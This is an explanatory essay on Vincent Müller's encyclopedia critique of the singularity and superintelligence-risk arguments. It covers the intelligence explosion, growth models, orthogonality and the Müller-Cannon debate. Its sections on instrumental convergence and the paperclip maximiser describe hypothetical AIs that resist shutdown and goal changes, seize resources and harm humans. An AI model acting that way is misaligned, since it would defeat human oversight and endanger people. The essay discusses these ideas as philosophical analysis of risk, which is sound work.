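# Vincent Müller's Stanford Encyclopedia critique of the arguments for a singularity and for risk from superintelligence

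## The encyclopedia entry and the argument it examines

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* is a survey article by the German philosopher Vincent C. Müller, who published it in April 2020 and rewrote it in 2026. Most of it concerns issues raised by existing technology, such as surveillance, manipulation, biased decisions, robots in care and war, and job losses. One section examines the more speculative argument that AI will surpass human intelligence, escape human control and perhaps end the human species. Müller doubts parts of this argument, but in both versions he holds that it deserves discussion.

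Müller is a professor of the ethics and philosophy of AI at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, where he directs the Centre for Philosophy and AI Research. He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains the best-known version of the argument Müller examines, surveyed AI experts about when machines would reach human ability. Müller also edited the journal issue in which Bostrom first set out one of the argument's central premises.

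The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is an online reference work whose contributors keep their own entries up to date. It had nearly 1,600 entries when Müller's was published, according to the University of Leeds announcement *Dr Vincent Müller publishes Stanford Encyclopedia Article on Ethics of AI* (2020). The encyclopedia archives older versions, so readers can compare section 2.10 of the 2020 entry, "Singularity", with its replacement, section 2.8 of the 2026 entry, "Superintelligence & Existential Risk". The revision appeared on 27 March 2026, according to the encyclopedia's change log, *New in this Archive*. In it, Müller describes the state of AI as of "early 2026".

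### From better machines to a singularity

Stories about creations that take over are older than computers. Müller mentions Samuel Butler's 1863 letter "Darwin among the Machines" and Karel Čapek's 1920 play, which introduced the word "robot". The mathematician I. J. Good turned the idea into an argument in 1965, and Müller quotes it in both versions.

Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it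 under control".

The first step is true more or less by definition, since a machine that beats humans at everything intellectual beats them at machine design. The explosion also requires each generation to improve on the one before by enough, and quickly enough, to produce runaway growth, which Good's definition does not guarantee.

Writers now use *superintelligence* where Good wrote "ultraintelligent". Bostrom defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Müller sometimes sets the bar lower and calls a system superintelligent once it surpasses the human level. A machine slightly better than a person at most things could meet this lower bar but not Bostrom's. The *singularity* is the point after which AI drives its own development, out of human control and hard to predict. Müller cites the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil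 for this idea.

Kurzweil based his prediction of the singularity on the growth of computing power, which had doubled about every two years since 1970, in line with Moore's law on the number of transistors on a chip. He expected the doubling to continue for some time, and predicted supercomputers with the computing capacity of a human by 2010, "mind uploading" (moving a person's mind onto a computer) by 2030 and the singularity by 2045.

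Kurzweil's trend concerns the computing power that a given sum of money buys, but spending has also grown. In the 2020 entry, Müller cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, now the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Danny Hernandez. They estimated that the computing power available to train an AI system doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, a 300,000-fold increase. Doubling every two years would have produced a sevenfold increase. The 2026 entry replaces this estimate with the more general statement that computing power has grown faster than Kurzweil predicted since about 2010, because computation became much cheaper and investment rose massively. Müller adds that AI systems have since passed many benchmarks and that estimates of when they might reach human professional ability have changed. For contrast, he gives the older estimate from his survey with Bostrom.

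Müller thinks Kurzweil is right that people underestimate exponential growth, and he offers a small test. Take 30 steps, the first one metre long and each twice as long as the one before. How far do you get? His answer is the Moon, which is if anything too modest. After *n* steps the distance in metres is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1.

If the first step is one metre long and each later step is twice as long as the one before, 10 steps cover about one kilometre, 20 cover about 1,050 kilometres, and 30 cover 2^30 − 1 metres, or about 1.07 million kilometres. The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away. The walker passes it during the 29th step, which raises the total distance from 268,000 to 537,000 kilometres, and after the 30th is nearly three times as far away as the Moon.

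Almost all of the distance comes at the end. The last step is a metre longer than the other 29 together, and the first 20 steps cover less than 0.3% of the way to the Moon. Intuitive estimates are wrong because they extend the early steps in something like a straight line.

The test holds for any quantity that keeps doubling, but it doesn't show whether intelligence is such a quantity or how long the hardware trend will last. Müller sees "obvious weaknesses" in identifying intelligence with processing power. A thousand times more computation might make a system vastly more capable, or it might add a few points to its score on an exam. Still, he attributes most progress in AI to faster processors, larger storage and higher investment, so the growth of hardware is some evidence about the growth of ability, though not a measure of it.

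Müller takes a version of the argument from the philosopher David Chalmers and calls it the more common one. It avoids this difficulty because it concerns growth in intelligence itself. Müller also lists routes to superintelligence that do not depend on ever faster computers, such as emulating a complete human brain, biological enhancement, or networks and organisations. The failure of Moore's law would therefore weaken Kurzweil's timetable more than it would weaken the argument.

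### From superintelligence to extinction

A singularity need not be a disaster, and Kurzweil looks forward to one. The argument that superintelligence is dangerous also needs premises about power and goals.

The premise about power, as Müller writes it, is that if superintelligent systems wanted to end human existence, their superior intelligence would give them the means. This raises the "control problem" of how humans could stay in control of an AI system once it is superintelligent. In 2020 he notes that the difficulty depends a good deal on how fast the system gets to that level. By 2026 he thinks control by "mere humans" after deployment looks very difficult, even for a system that only answers questions. He says most of the discussion is about giving the system the right values at the design stage, so that nobody has to control it later.

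Losing control of a superintelligence would matter less if greater intelligence made it more moral. Müller points to a Kantian tradition in ethics which holds that more rational beings understand better what is moral and are better able to act on it. Those who argue that superintelligence is a risk have to deny that it would be benevolent for this reason, and they rely on what Bostrom named the *orthogonality thesis*. Bostrom (2012) writes in *The Superintelligent Will*: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He explains that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal".

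An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* only as a means to something else. The term "orthogonal" comes from geometry, where a point's position on one axis does not determine its position on the other. By "intelligence" Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, regardless of whether the ends are worthwhile. He allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that badly wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The orthogonality thesis is only about which agents are possible, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing.

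Taken alone, orthogonality gives us strange machines and not yet dangerous ones. A superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi sounds harmless enough. Bostrom's second thesis, *instrumental convergence*, is meant to close this gap. Very different final goals, he argues, favour the same means:

- An agent with a goal for the future can usually do more for it by still being around. It therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it places no value on its own survival.
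- It is also more likely to reach the goal if it still has that goal later, which gives it a reason to stop anyone from changing it.
- Better technology, and more matter and energy, help with almost any project.

The standard illustration, from a 2003 paper, is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Even without malice, it would have reason to harm humans, because they might try to switch it off and because their bodies and everything they live on consist of matter that could be made into paperclips. A more modest goal is not obviously safer. Bostrom considers an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to recheck that there really are 32, so long as checking had no relevant downside and no other action served its goal better.

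Bostrom grants that convergent reasons hold in a wide range of situations, but not all. An agent with rivals of similar power may gain nothing by trying to seize resources, and an agent might even serve its goal best by promoting human welfare. But Bostrom worries that such good behaviour would last only while it remained useful. If the pi-calculator came to expect that it could calculate more digits in a world without people, it would act against them.

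The argument then leads to *existential risk* (XRisk), which Müller uses here to mean the risk of human extinction, though other writers use the term more broadly. He describes two ways extinction could happen. Superintelligent systems might have preferences that conflict with human existence and decide to end it, or they might end it incidentally because they do not care.

### What Müller changed in 2026

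In 2020 Müller said the task of an article like his was to analyse the issues and deflate the non-issues. In the 2026 entry he keeps that aim but adds that one should remain cautious in judging which issues are important. He does not explain the particular changes to the section on superintelligence, but some of them are substantial.

Müller now presents the argument as a "classic narrative" with two steps. First, AI on its current course will surpass human intelligence, leading to a singularity. Second, there is then a significant probability of massive negative consequences, including extinction. In his account, optimists such as Kurzweil and Amodei accept the first step and expect things to go well, while pessimists such as Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the danger, think the risk in the second step follows from the first. In the 2020 entry, he instead discussed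 the singularity, extinction and control in three separate subsections, and divided the debate into technophiles who focus on benefits and technophiles who focus on risks.

One objection has gone altogether. In 2020 Müller wrote that Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to assume that intelligence is one-dimensional, so that one could rank any two intelligent agents against each other. Neither of them, he complained, discusses intelligence at any length in their books. The new section has no counterpart to this, nor to his remark that nobody had investigated the assumptions of the singularity narrative in detail. (Defenders of the argument have replies to the point about dimensions.)

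The word "myth" has a different role in the 2026 entry. In the 2020 entry, Müller wrote that the philosophically interesting question is whether the singularity is just a "myth" and not on the trajectory of actual AI research, citing Luciano Floridi and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia. He said that AI practitioners often assume it is a myth, perhaps because they fear bad publicity or overestimate the practical problems, or perhaps because they have good reasons. In the 2026 entry, he puts Floridi's and Ganascia's contributions among those that "have tried to stop the discussion", and in the same sentence he describes how avoiding existential risk has become a common theme at the major AI companies. He still lists as matters of debate whether current AI is heading for a singularity and whether one is possible at all.

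Müller also dropped the contrast that ended the 2020 section. There he quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who thinks the real problem is that computers are too stupid and have already taken over the world. Müller wrote that such critics would say we need an ethics for the "small" problems of actual AI and have less need for the "big ethics" of existential risk. The new section opens by distinguishing short-term from long-term AI ethics and suggesting that long-term problems may be serious enough to deserve attention now. In the old text, he wrote that it does not really matter whether the singularity comes in 30, 300 or 3,000 years, and he changed these figures to 3, 30 and 3,000 in the new one.

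The 2026 revision is more exact about orthogonality. In the 2020 entry, Müller wrote that defenders of the argument claim that "rationality and morality are entirely independent dimensions", which is stronger than what Bostrom wrote. Bostrom deliberately avoided the word "rationality" because some philosophers count sensitivity to objective reasons as part of it. Müller now quotes Bostrom's formulation and cites work on both sides. In a joint paper, he and Michael Cannon find two incompatible notions of intelligence in the argument, while the philosopher Leonard Dung supports orthogonality. The term "instrumental convergence" appears only in the 2026 revision. The 2020 entry already included the paperclip maximiser, but as a modern King Midas, an example of a wish with unforeseen consequences.

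Müller defends discussing existential risk in nearly the same way in both versions. People who find the arguments for it unconvincing may still be wrong, so the subject is worth their time even if they think the probability very low. In 2026 he adds the complication that such discussion often goes together with what philosophers call "fanaticism", the view that a very large long-run benefit, even at low probability, outweighs a medium-sized one that we can securely foresee. Philosophers disagree about whether that view is acceptable, and Müller comments that erring on the side of caution has downsides too.

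## Objections to the claim that a singularity will happen

### Intelligence on a single scale

In his 2020 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Müller objects to treating intelligence as one-dimensional. His objection concerns total order, which means that any two items can be ranked, as numbers can. Agents with several abilities may not have such an order. Suppose one agent scores 9 out of 10 at proving theorems and 4 at judging research proposals, while another scores 5 and 8. Each is better at one task, so nobody can say which is more intelligent without deciding how much each task counts. If theorems have weight *w* and judging has weight 1 − *w*, the first agent's average is 4 + 5*w* and the second's is 8 − 3*w*. The first agent's average is higher if *w* is above one half, and the second's is higher if *w* is below.

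Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not depend on a single scale of intelligence, because a machine that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains would score higher than us under almost any weighting of those domains. But the definition only describes the end point. Good's argument also requires each machine along the way to be a better designer than the last, and Müller's complaint that Kurzweil and Bostrom say little about intelligence has more force against this requirement. A rough notion of intelligence may be enough to justify investigating an explosion, but not to show that one would happen.

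One could defend the rough notion of intelligence by pointing out that abilities tend to go together. A champion sprinter may be a mediocre high jumper, but people who are good at one sport are usually better than average at others, so it makes sense to call one person fitter than another. Intelligence could be similar if the same improvements in method raise many abilities at once. This is an empirical question, and abilities that are correlated in humans may not be correlated in machines.

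Chalmers (2010) gets by with less. He restates the argument without any general notion of intelligence, using two capacities, *G* and *H*. *G* might be programming ability, and *H* is anything we care about, such as the ability to do science or to build weapons. He needs two premises:

- *G* is self-amplifying. We can create a system with more *G* than we have, and from there on, multiplying a system's *G* by some factor multiplies the *G* of the best system it can create by at least as much.
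- *G* "loosely tracks" *H*. For any level of *H*, however high, there is a level of *G* beyond which every system exceeds it.

Suppose the best system people can build has δ times as much *G* as they do, with δ greater than 1. The first premise implies that this system can build one with at least δ times its own *G*, so after *n* generations *G* is at least δ^n times the human level. If δ is 1.1, *G* passes 100 times the human level after 49 generations. The second premise implies that *H* must eventually rise too, though possibly much more slowly. The argument assumes there are no "defeaters", Chalmers's term for things like wars, shortages and decisions not to build the next system.

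He also shows how to weaken the premises. They need to hold only within one type of system, and *G* need only track the ability to create systems with *H*. For example, a machine that is good at design could be a poor scientist as long as it can build another machine that is a good scientist.

This greatly weakens the point about total order, but leaves a narrower worry, which Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle, that programming ability might explode while few other capacities improve. He considers the extent of the correlations an open question, but suspects that enough capacities would rise together to make an explosion interesting.

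The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which would make little sense if models that excelled on some tests did no better on the rest. But anyone can average a set of scores, as with the two agents above, so the index does not show that a single ability lies behind them. According to OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.

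Models have done less well at judging research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and measured how often their preferences matched those of experienced researchers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance.

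With only 92 pairs, someone flipping a coin would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty, so these results cannot separate models with similar scores. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* also suspected that the test was unfair to both sides, since the humans seemed to spend only about ten minutes on each proposal, and the model wrote little and could not search the web. Even so, a family of models that is close to the ceiling in mathematics has shown no sign of matching experts on this test. Müller was right that a system can be strong in one ability and weak in another. Whether this counts against an intelligence explosion depends mainly on whether AI research requires the abilities that lag behind.

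### Whether the growth would last

Müller's 2020 entry also lists ways a singularity might fail to occur. It may be conceptually or practically impossible, or people may prevent it.

Philosophers such as John Searle hold that a machine could behave just as we do and understand nothing. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood them. He takes the possibility of prevention more seriously, and thinks that if anything stops an intelligence explosion, it will most likely be a lack of motivation to bring it about or a motivation to stop it. When he raised the subject with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, however, the consensus was that the government would not step in, because a foreign power would then be more likely to get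 there first.

The remaining objection is the practical one that a singularity is a "myth", a view the roboticist Rodney Brooks shares with Floridi and Ganascia. The philosopher David Thorstad, whom Müller cites in 2026, has developed this objection in the most detail. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may come close to the human level, but he attacks the assumption about growth.

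The singularity claim makes a very strong assumption about how fast intelligence will grow. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. Most defenders therefore have in mind hyperbolic growth, which approaches infinity at a finite date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Curves like this can fit the data well for a while. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to the world's population, which on their model would become infinite by 2026. In the United Nations projection that Thorstad uses, the population levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

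Thorstad thinks the burden of proof lies with the defenders, and he gives reasons to expect a slowdown. The main reason is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs approved by US regulators. In the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because firms greatly increased the labour and capital they put into research while research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not remove the difficulty, because it lies in the research problems themselves.

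Growth can also hit a bottleneck. If nine-tenths of the work in some process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the process is only ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power plants, and nobody can speed them all up by a factor of thousands overnight. Hardware also faces physical limits, since the transistors in the best circuits are already only about ten atoms wide.

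Thorstad's last reason is that exponential growth in computing power has produced, at best, linear growth in performance. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. This argument is weaker than it looks, at least for the games, because chess players' Elo ratings are already logarithmic. Every 400 points added to the gap between two players multiplies the stronger player's expected odds by ten, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in odds. Chalmers had noticed the general problem that nearly any measure of intelligence on which his argument works can be rescaled into one on which it fails. Thorstad replies that defenders may choose a measure, provided that gains on it bring proportional gains in the ability to design AI. Transistor counts grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and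 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

A small change in the assumptions greatly changes the result. With gains of 10% in every generation, Chalmers's machines pass a hundredfold increase after 49 generations. If the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he replies that small differences in ability can have large effects. He suggests that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than the average person, and the result was the computer. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the very beginning of the field, when no one had yet made the easiest discoveries. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

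The fullest reply to Thorstad comes from Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and a co-author. In *Rebooting the singularity*, they take on the growth assumptions directly with a mathematical model. A simplified model of this kind shows what the dispute turns on. Let *S* be all the research effort so far and *A* the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that each doubling of *S* doubles *A* *r* times, so that *A* = *S*^*r*. Once AI systems do the research, more efficient software means that more of them can run on the same chips. Effort then accumulates in proportion to *A*:

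d*S*/d*t* = *S*^*r*

If *r* is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if *r* is above 1, growth is hyperbolic until it meets some limit. In all three cases, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last. Good ideas can therefore keep getting harder to find while progress speeds up, as long as the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. Thorstad's examples of drugs and transistors show that research productivity falls, as it does for any value of *r*, but they do not by themselves show that it falls fast enough to prevent an explosion.

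Nobody knows *r* with any precision. One estimate that Davidson and the co-author use, for algorithms that solve a class of optimisation problems called linear programming, has a 90% interval from 0.82 to 2.42, which is wide enough to include both progress that slows down and an intelligence explosion.

The model also assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. A commenter on the draft doubted this because copies of one system share the same blind spots, and science depends on people who disagree. The reply was that a company hiring more and more engineers has to settle for weaker ones, while copies of its best engineer would all be equally good and could retrain in different fields. This reply seems fair for a handful of copies but much less so for a million.

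Davidson and the co-author also defend a weaker version of the hypothesis, which they find much better supported and nearly as worrying for safety. The abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, similarly argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change what AI systems can do within a short time, in ways that matter for safety. Thorstad also leaves room for such a change, allowing that falling research productivity may not greatly threaten a process that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. How far ahead of us AI must get before it is dangerous is a separate question, and a thousandfold lead may be far more than is necessary.

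Current research makes the "myth" objection harder to maintain in its original form. Fortune (2026) reported in September on a post in which OpenAI described how far it had automated its own AI research. The company wrote that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors. The goal may still be impossible, but researchers are now working toward it.

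AI systems have had successes at this work when they could measure the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten measurable faults, such as deception, in small models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

Language models do less well at choosing what to work on. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models picked the right tasks and methods but rarely arrived at the concrete approaches that researchers pursued. Experts who compared proposals and papers without knowing which were which gave the worst marks to the proposals with no human counterpart. These ratings are a useful check because a proposal that nobody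 else thought of could be brilliant, which makes resemblance to human work a questionable standard.

Choosing a research direction looks like one of Thorstad's bottlenecks. Suppose it takes a tenth of the total effort and AI makes everything else instantaneous. Research would then go only ten times faster until machines learned to choose directions too. That is far slower than Bostrom's scenario, in which growth becomes infinite in 18 months, but it would still fit a decade of progress into a year. The evidence so far favours Thorstad against the hyperbolic version of the claim, but does little to undermine the weaker one.

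### Whether a very low probability is enough

Someone who fully agrees with Thorstad might still give the singularity a probability above zero, and Müller thinks that is enough reason to discuss it. In 2020 he supported this by citing Kant's remark that philosophy is not on the "secure path of a science". He added that AI may not be either, so confident predictions in both fields tend to go wrong.

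The same reasoning can prove too much. Suppose that one programme is certain to save 1,000 lives, and that another project has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing human extinction. If extinction would prevent 10^15 future lives, the project saves 10^−9 × 10^15 = one million lives on average, and a person who maximises expected value has to choose it. The answer is the same if the chance is a thousand times smaller and the number of future lives is a thousand times larger. Accepting that answer every time is the fanaticism that Müller mentions in his 2026 entry. In practice, according to Thorstad, the singularity hypothesis helped to move charitable giving away from global health and development and towards preventing existential catastrophe.

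Müller wants to discuss the risk from superintelligence without being a fanatic about it. In *Short-Term or Long-Term AI Ethics?*, Müller (2025) rejects the idea that we have to choose between the present problems of AI and its possible future ones, since any rational agent considers both. He argues that the choice seems forced only to someone who believes we are in a very unusual situation, which he calls an "ethical singularity". The one serious argument he finds for this belief assumes that the long term is ethically "significantly different" and that this difference demands fanaticism. He sees little in favour of either premise and recommends returning to the "normal balance" of expected utility, working on near and distant problems at the same time.

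*On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026) argues that the belief that the two fields compete for a fixed pool of attention and money rests mostly on misunderstandings, and that both would do better to join forces against those who want to accelerate AI.

Expected utility may not do what Müller needs it to do, since the case for the one-in-a-billion project was itself an expected utility calculation. To avoid the fanatical answer, one must cap the value the future can have, ignore probabilities below some threshold, or deny that the stakes are so large. Each of these is controversial. Müller's argument therefore depends mostly on rebutting his first target, the claim that the long term is significantly different.

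He may not need any of this for his more modest purpose. Paying a few philosophers to write papers costs very little, so even a small chance of a large benefit justifies it without astronomical numbers. The charge of fanaticism is also convincing only if the probability is tiny. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and wants to spend money on reducing it is reasoning like someone who buys fire insurance.

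Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne dispute that the probability is tiny. As Müller reports in his 2026 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that people who dismiss the speculative stories about destruction are telling equally speculative "survival stories". If the argument for extinction rests on a series of premises, anyone who expects humanity to survive must expect at least one premise to fail. For example, AI research might stall, governments might stop it, very powerful systems might turn out to have goals we can live with, or people might manage to keep control of them.

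Together these stories can be reassuring, but they have to be very likely before the risk becomes negligible. If there are four independent stories, each with an even chance of being true, the chance that all four are false is one in sixteen, or about 6%. To get that down to one in a million, each would need a probability of about 97%. If the stories tend to be false together, as they might when competition drives everyone to hurry, the chance that all four are false is higher. Sceptics have seldom had to defend such figures. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that criticism of the focus on existential risk sometimes gets extensive media coverage but much less academic attention.

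Thorstad's survival story is better than most because he supports it with the records of drug research, semiconductors and population growth. He would also reject the suggestion that the two sides are equally speculative, because he thinks explosive growth is improbable at the outset and its defenders have to show that it is likelier. But his evidence concerns only one step of the argument. It makes a hyperbolic explosion unlikely but leaves open what would happen if machines became considerably more capable than people at an ordinary pace. Müller notes in the 2026 entry that the assessment of existential risk also depends on whether superintelligence arrives abruptly or incrementally. A slower arrival would give people more time to notice and correct problems, but it wouldn't guarantee that they did so.

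## Whether a general intelligence would keep a harmful goal

A machine far more capable than any human would be much less frightening if its ability also made it good. As Müller notes in both versions of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the argument for existential risk has to deny this Kantian idea, and its defenders rely on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to do so. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality: Can we have it both ways?* (Müller and Cannon 2021) argues that they cannot combine that thesis with the rest of their argument.

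### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the standard argument like this:

- Premise 1, the singularity claim: people may realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
- Premise 2, the orthogonality thesis: an agent could have any goal, however intelligent it is.
- Conclusion: there is a risk that superintelligent AI will drive humanity extinct.

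They accept each premise on its own reading but object to combining them, because they argue that "intelligence" changes meaning between the two. The same mistake occurs in the argument that a crow's feather is light and nothing light is dark, so a crow's feather is not dark. Each premise is true on one reading of "light", but no single reading makes both true.

Müller and Cannon argue that superintelligence, in the singularity claim, means more of the kind of intelligence humans have. They call this general intelligence and take it to include reflecting on one's goals. The orthogonality thesis instead concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to given goals. This is also the usual picture in decision theory. An agent starts with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. New evidence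 changes the agent's probabilities but not its utilities. Müller and Cannon cite the philosopher O. B. Vassend, who points out that the formal theory doesn't forbid updating the utilities instead, though hardly anyone has considered it.

Even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, what holds for the second need not hold for the first. A calculator serves an honest business and a crooked one equally well. An accountant can do the same sums but can also ask what they are for, so it doesn't follow that an accountant would serve both businesses equally well.

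The argument therefore works only if "intelligence" means the same thing in both premises. Orthogonality becomes doubtful if it means general intelligence, but if it means instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt that such a system could threaten humanity.

### Would a superintelligence revise its goals?

The case against orthogonality for general intelligence starts from the observation that people question their goals, especially when two of them conflict, and sometimes give one up on ethical grounds. Someone raised to count grains of sand could come to wonder whether it was worth doing. Philosophers commonly hold that people are responsible for an action only if they could respond to reasons for and against it, including moral ones. A superintelligence is supposed to exceed us in virtually every domain, so it would presumably also be better than us at questioning its goals and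 responding to moral reasons.

Müller and Cannon consider four reasons why a general intelligence might keep pursuing a harmful goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, it might be able to but not do so, it might reflect on them but never revise them, or it might revise them but not act on the revision. They find none of these explanations promising, because humans do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

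Humans do sometimes revise their goals, but that doesn't refute a thesis about which agents are possible. Some very capable people keep terrible goals all their lives. To rule out a superintelligence with a harmful goal, one would have to show that any sufficiently intelligent agent would revise such a goal, and in the right direction.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He immediately concedes that two of the four answers fail. An AI that could not reflect on its goals would be worse than us at ethical reasoning, so it would not be superintelligent. Since he uses "goal" for whatever an AI acts to achieve, an AI that "adopted" a new goal but kept acting on the old one would still have the old one.

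Häggström leaves open how often a superintelligence would question its final goal. It would think about instrumental goals all the time, because that is how it would achieve its final goal. Humans seem to question their ambitions more than other animals do, which might suggest that greater intelligence leads to more questioning of final goals. But he regards that as a wild extrapolation, and thinks the answer may depend on how people design the system.

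His defence rests mainly on the remaining answer, that reflection would rarely lead to revision. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for "better" is the number of paperclips, so it works out whether keeping its goal or changing it would lead to more of them. In most situations, keeping it would. The AI may fully understand the case for ecosystems but have no reason, by its own standard, to act on it.

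The same reasoning can also make the maximiser change its final goal. Häggström imagines that a still more powerful AI captures the maximiser, reads its source code and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation instead. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The maximiser obeys because that results in more paperclips.

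Some invented numbers show where it would draw the line. Suppose it could make 10^18 paperclips if left alone, trusts the promise of the heap, and gives probability *p* to the threat being real. Refusing is then worth (1 − *p*) × 10^18 paperclips and obeying is worth 10^17, so it obeys if *p* is above 0.9. At no point does it conclude that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. If the captor had wanted deserts, it would have switched to deserts. (Under functional decision theory, a controversial approach partly intended to make agents immune to blackmail, it apparently would not give in.)

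The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't judge its goal by some more fundamental measure of value. Häggström answered that the goal of a machine that did this would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that" all along, not simply to make paperclips. This reply saves the thought experiment, but almost by definition, because it implies that any agent that gives up a final goal for a worthier one never had that final goal.

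People do seem to give up final goals, so the defenders need to explain why an AI might not. Dung (2024) offers two explanations in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* The first is that our real final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. But hunger strikers let other aims override the drive for food, sometimes until they die, so that drive is at least not their only final goal. The second, better explanation is that the goals of many AI systems come from a training process that is independent of their reasoning, which may not be true of our goals.

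Unstable goals would not be much comfort either. The forum essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* disputes that a reflective, self-improving intelligence would keep a crude final goal left over from training, but it also accepts that intelligence does not imply human morality. An AI that stopped pursuing paperclips might adopt another goal that is just as bad for us.

### Relativism and missing motivation

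Müller and Cannon consider two extra assumptions that might repair the argument. The first is relativism about goals. If no goal is better than any other, even a perfect reasoner has nothing to discover by reflecting on its goals, and orthogonality holds for general intelligence too. They think this is awkward, because people who warn of existential risk would then only mean that extinction is bad in *their* ethics, and could not even discuss the matter with someone who welcomed it. If the argument depends on relativism, its defenders should say so and justify it. Müller and Cannon find that the defenders have done neither.

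Häggström calls this a straw man. He is very sceptical of moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's goals or attitudes, yet he discusses the pros and cons of ethical positions almost daily. He seems right that a sceptic can do this, since two people who both care about suffering can argue about factory farming without first settling whether there are moral facts. The argument also may not need relativism, because a paperclip maximiser that judges every option by how many paperclips it would produce would keep its goal even if paperclips were objectively worthless.

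The second repair is that an AI might have moral insight but no motivation to follow it. Kant held that real insight into what is right brings the motivation to do it, and Hume denied this. Müller and Cannon ask whether insight without motivation is possible, whether a superintelligence could lack motivation altogether, and whether it would be a threat if it did. Only the first question applies to the paperclip maximiser, because it is strongly motivated to make paperclips and lacks only moral motivation.

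They also think that someone who makes this repair no longer needs orthogonality. Dung thinks the repair only states what orthogonality meant all along, which is that intelligence is separate from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might answer questions about what it ought to do better than any human, and write excellent ethics papers, without caring about any of it. One reader of Müller and Cannon's paper, a moral realist, made much the same objection. Even if the AI knows it is wrong to turn people into paperclips, this reader did not see how that knowledge would change what it does.

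This seems to answer the first half of the dilemma by showing that such an agent is possible, but it leaves open how likely one is. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence depend on each other, so one could not easily remove the first without damaging the second. He points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths. In a summary of his paper, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the 20th century supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception.

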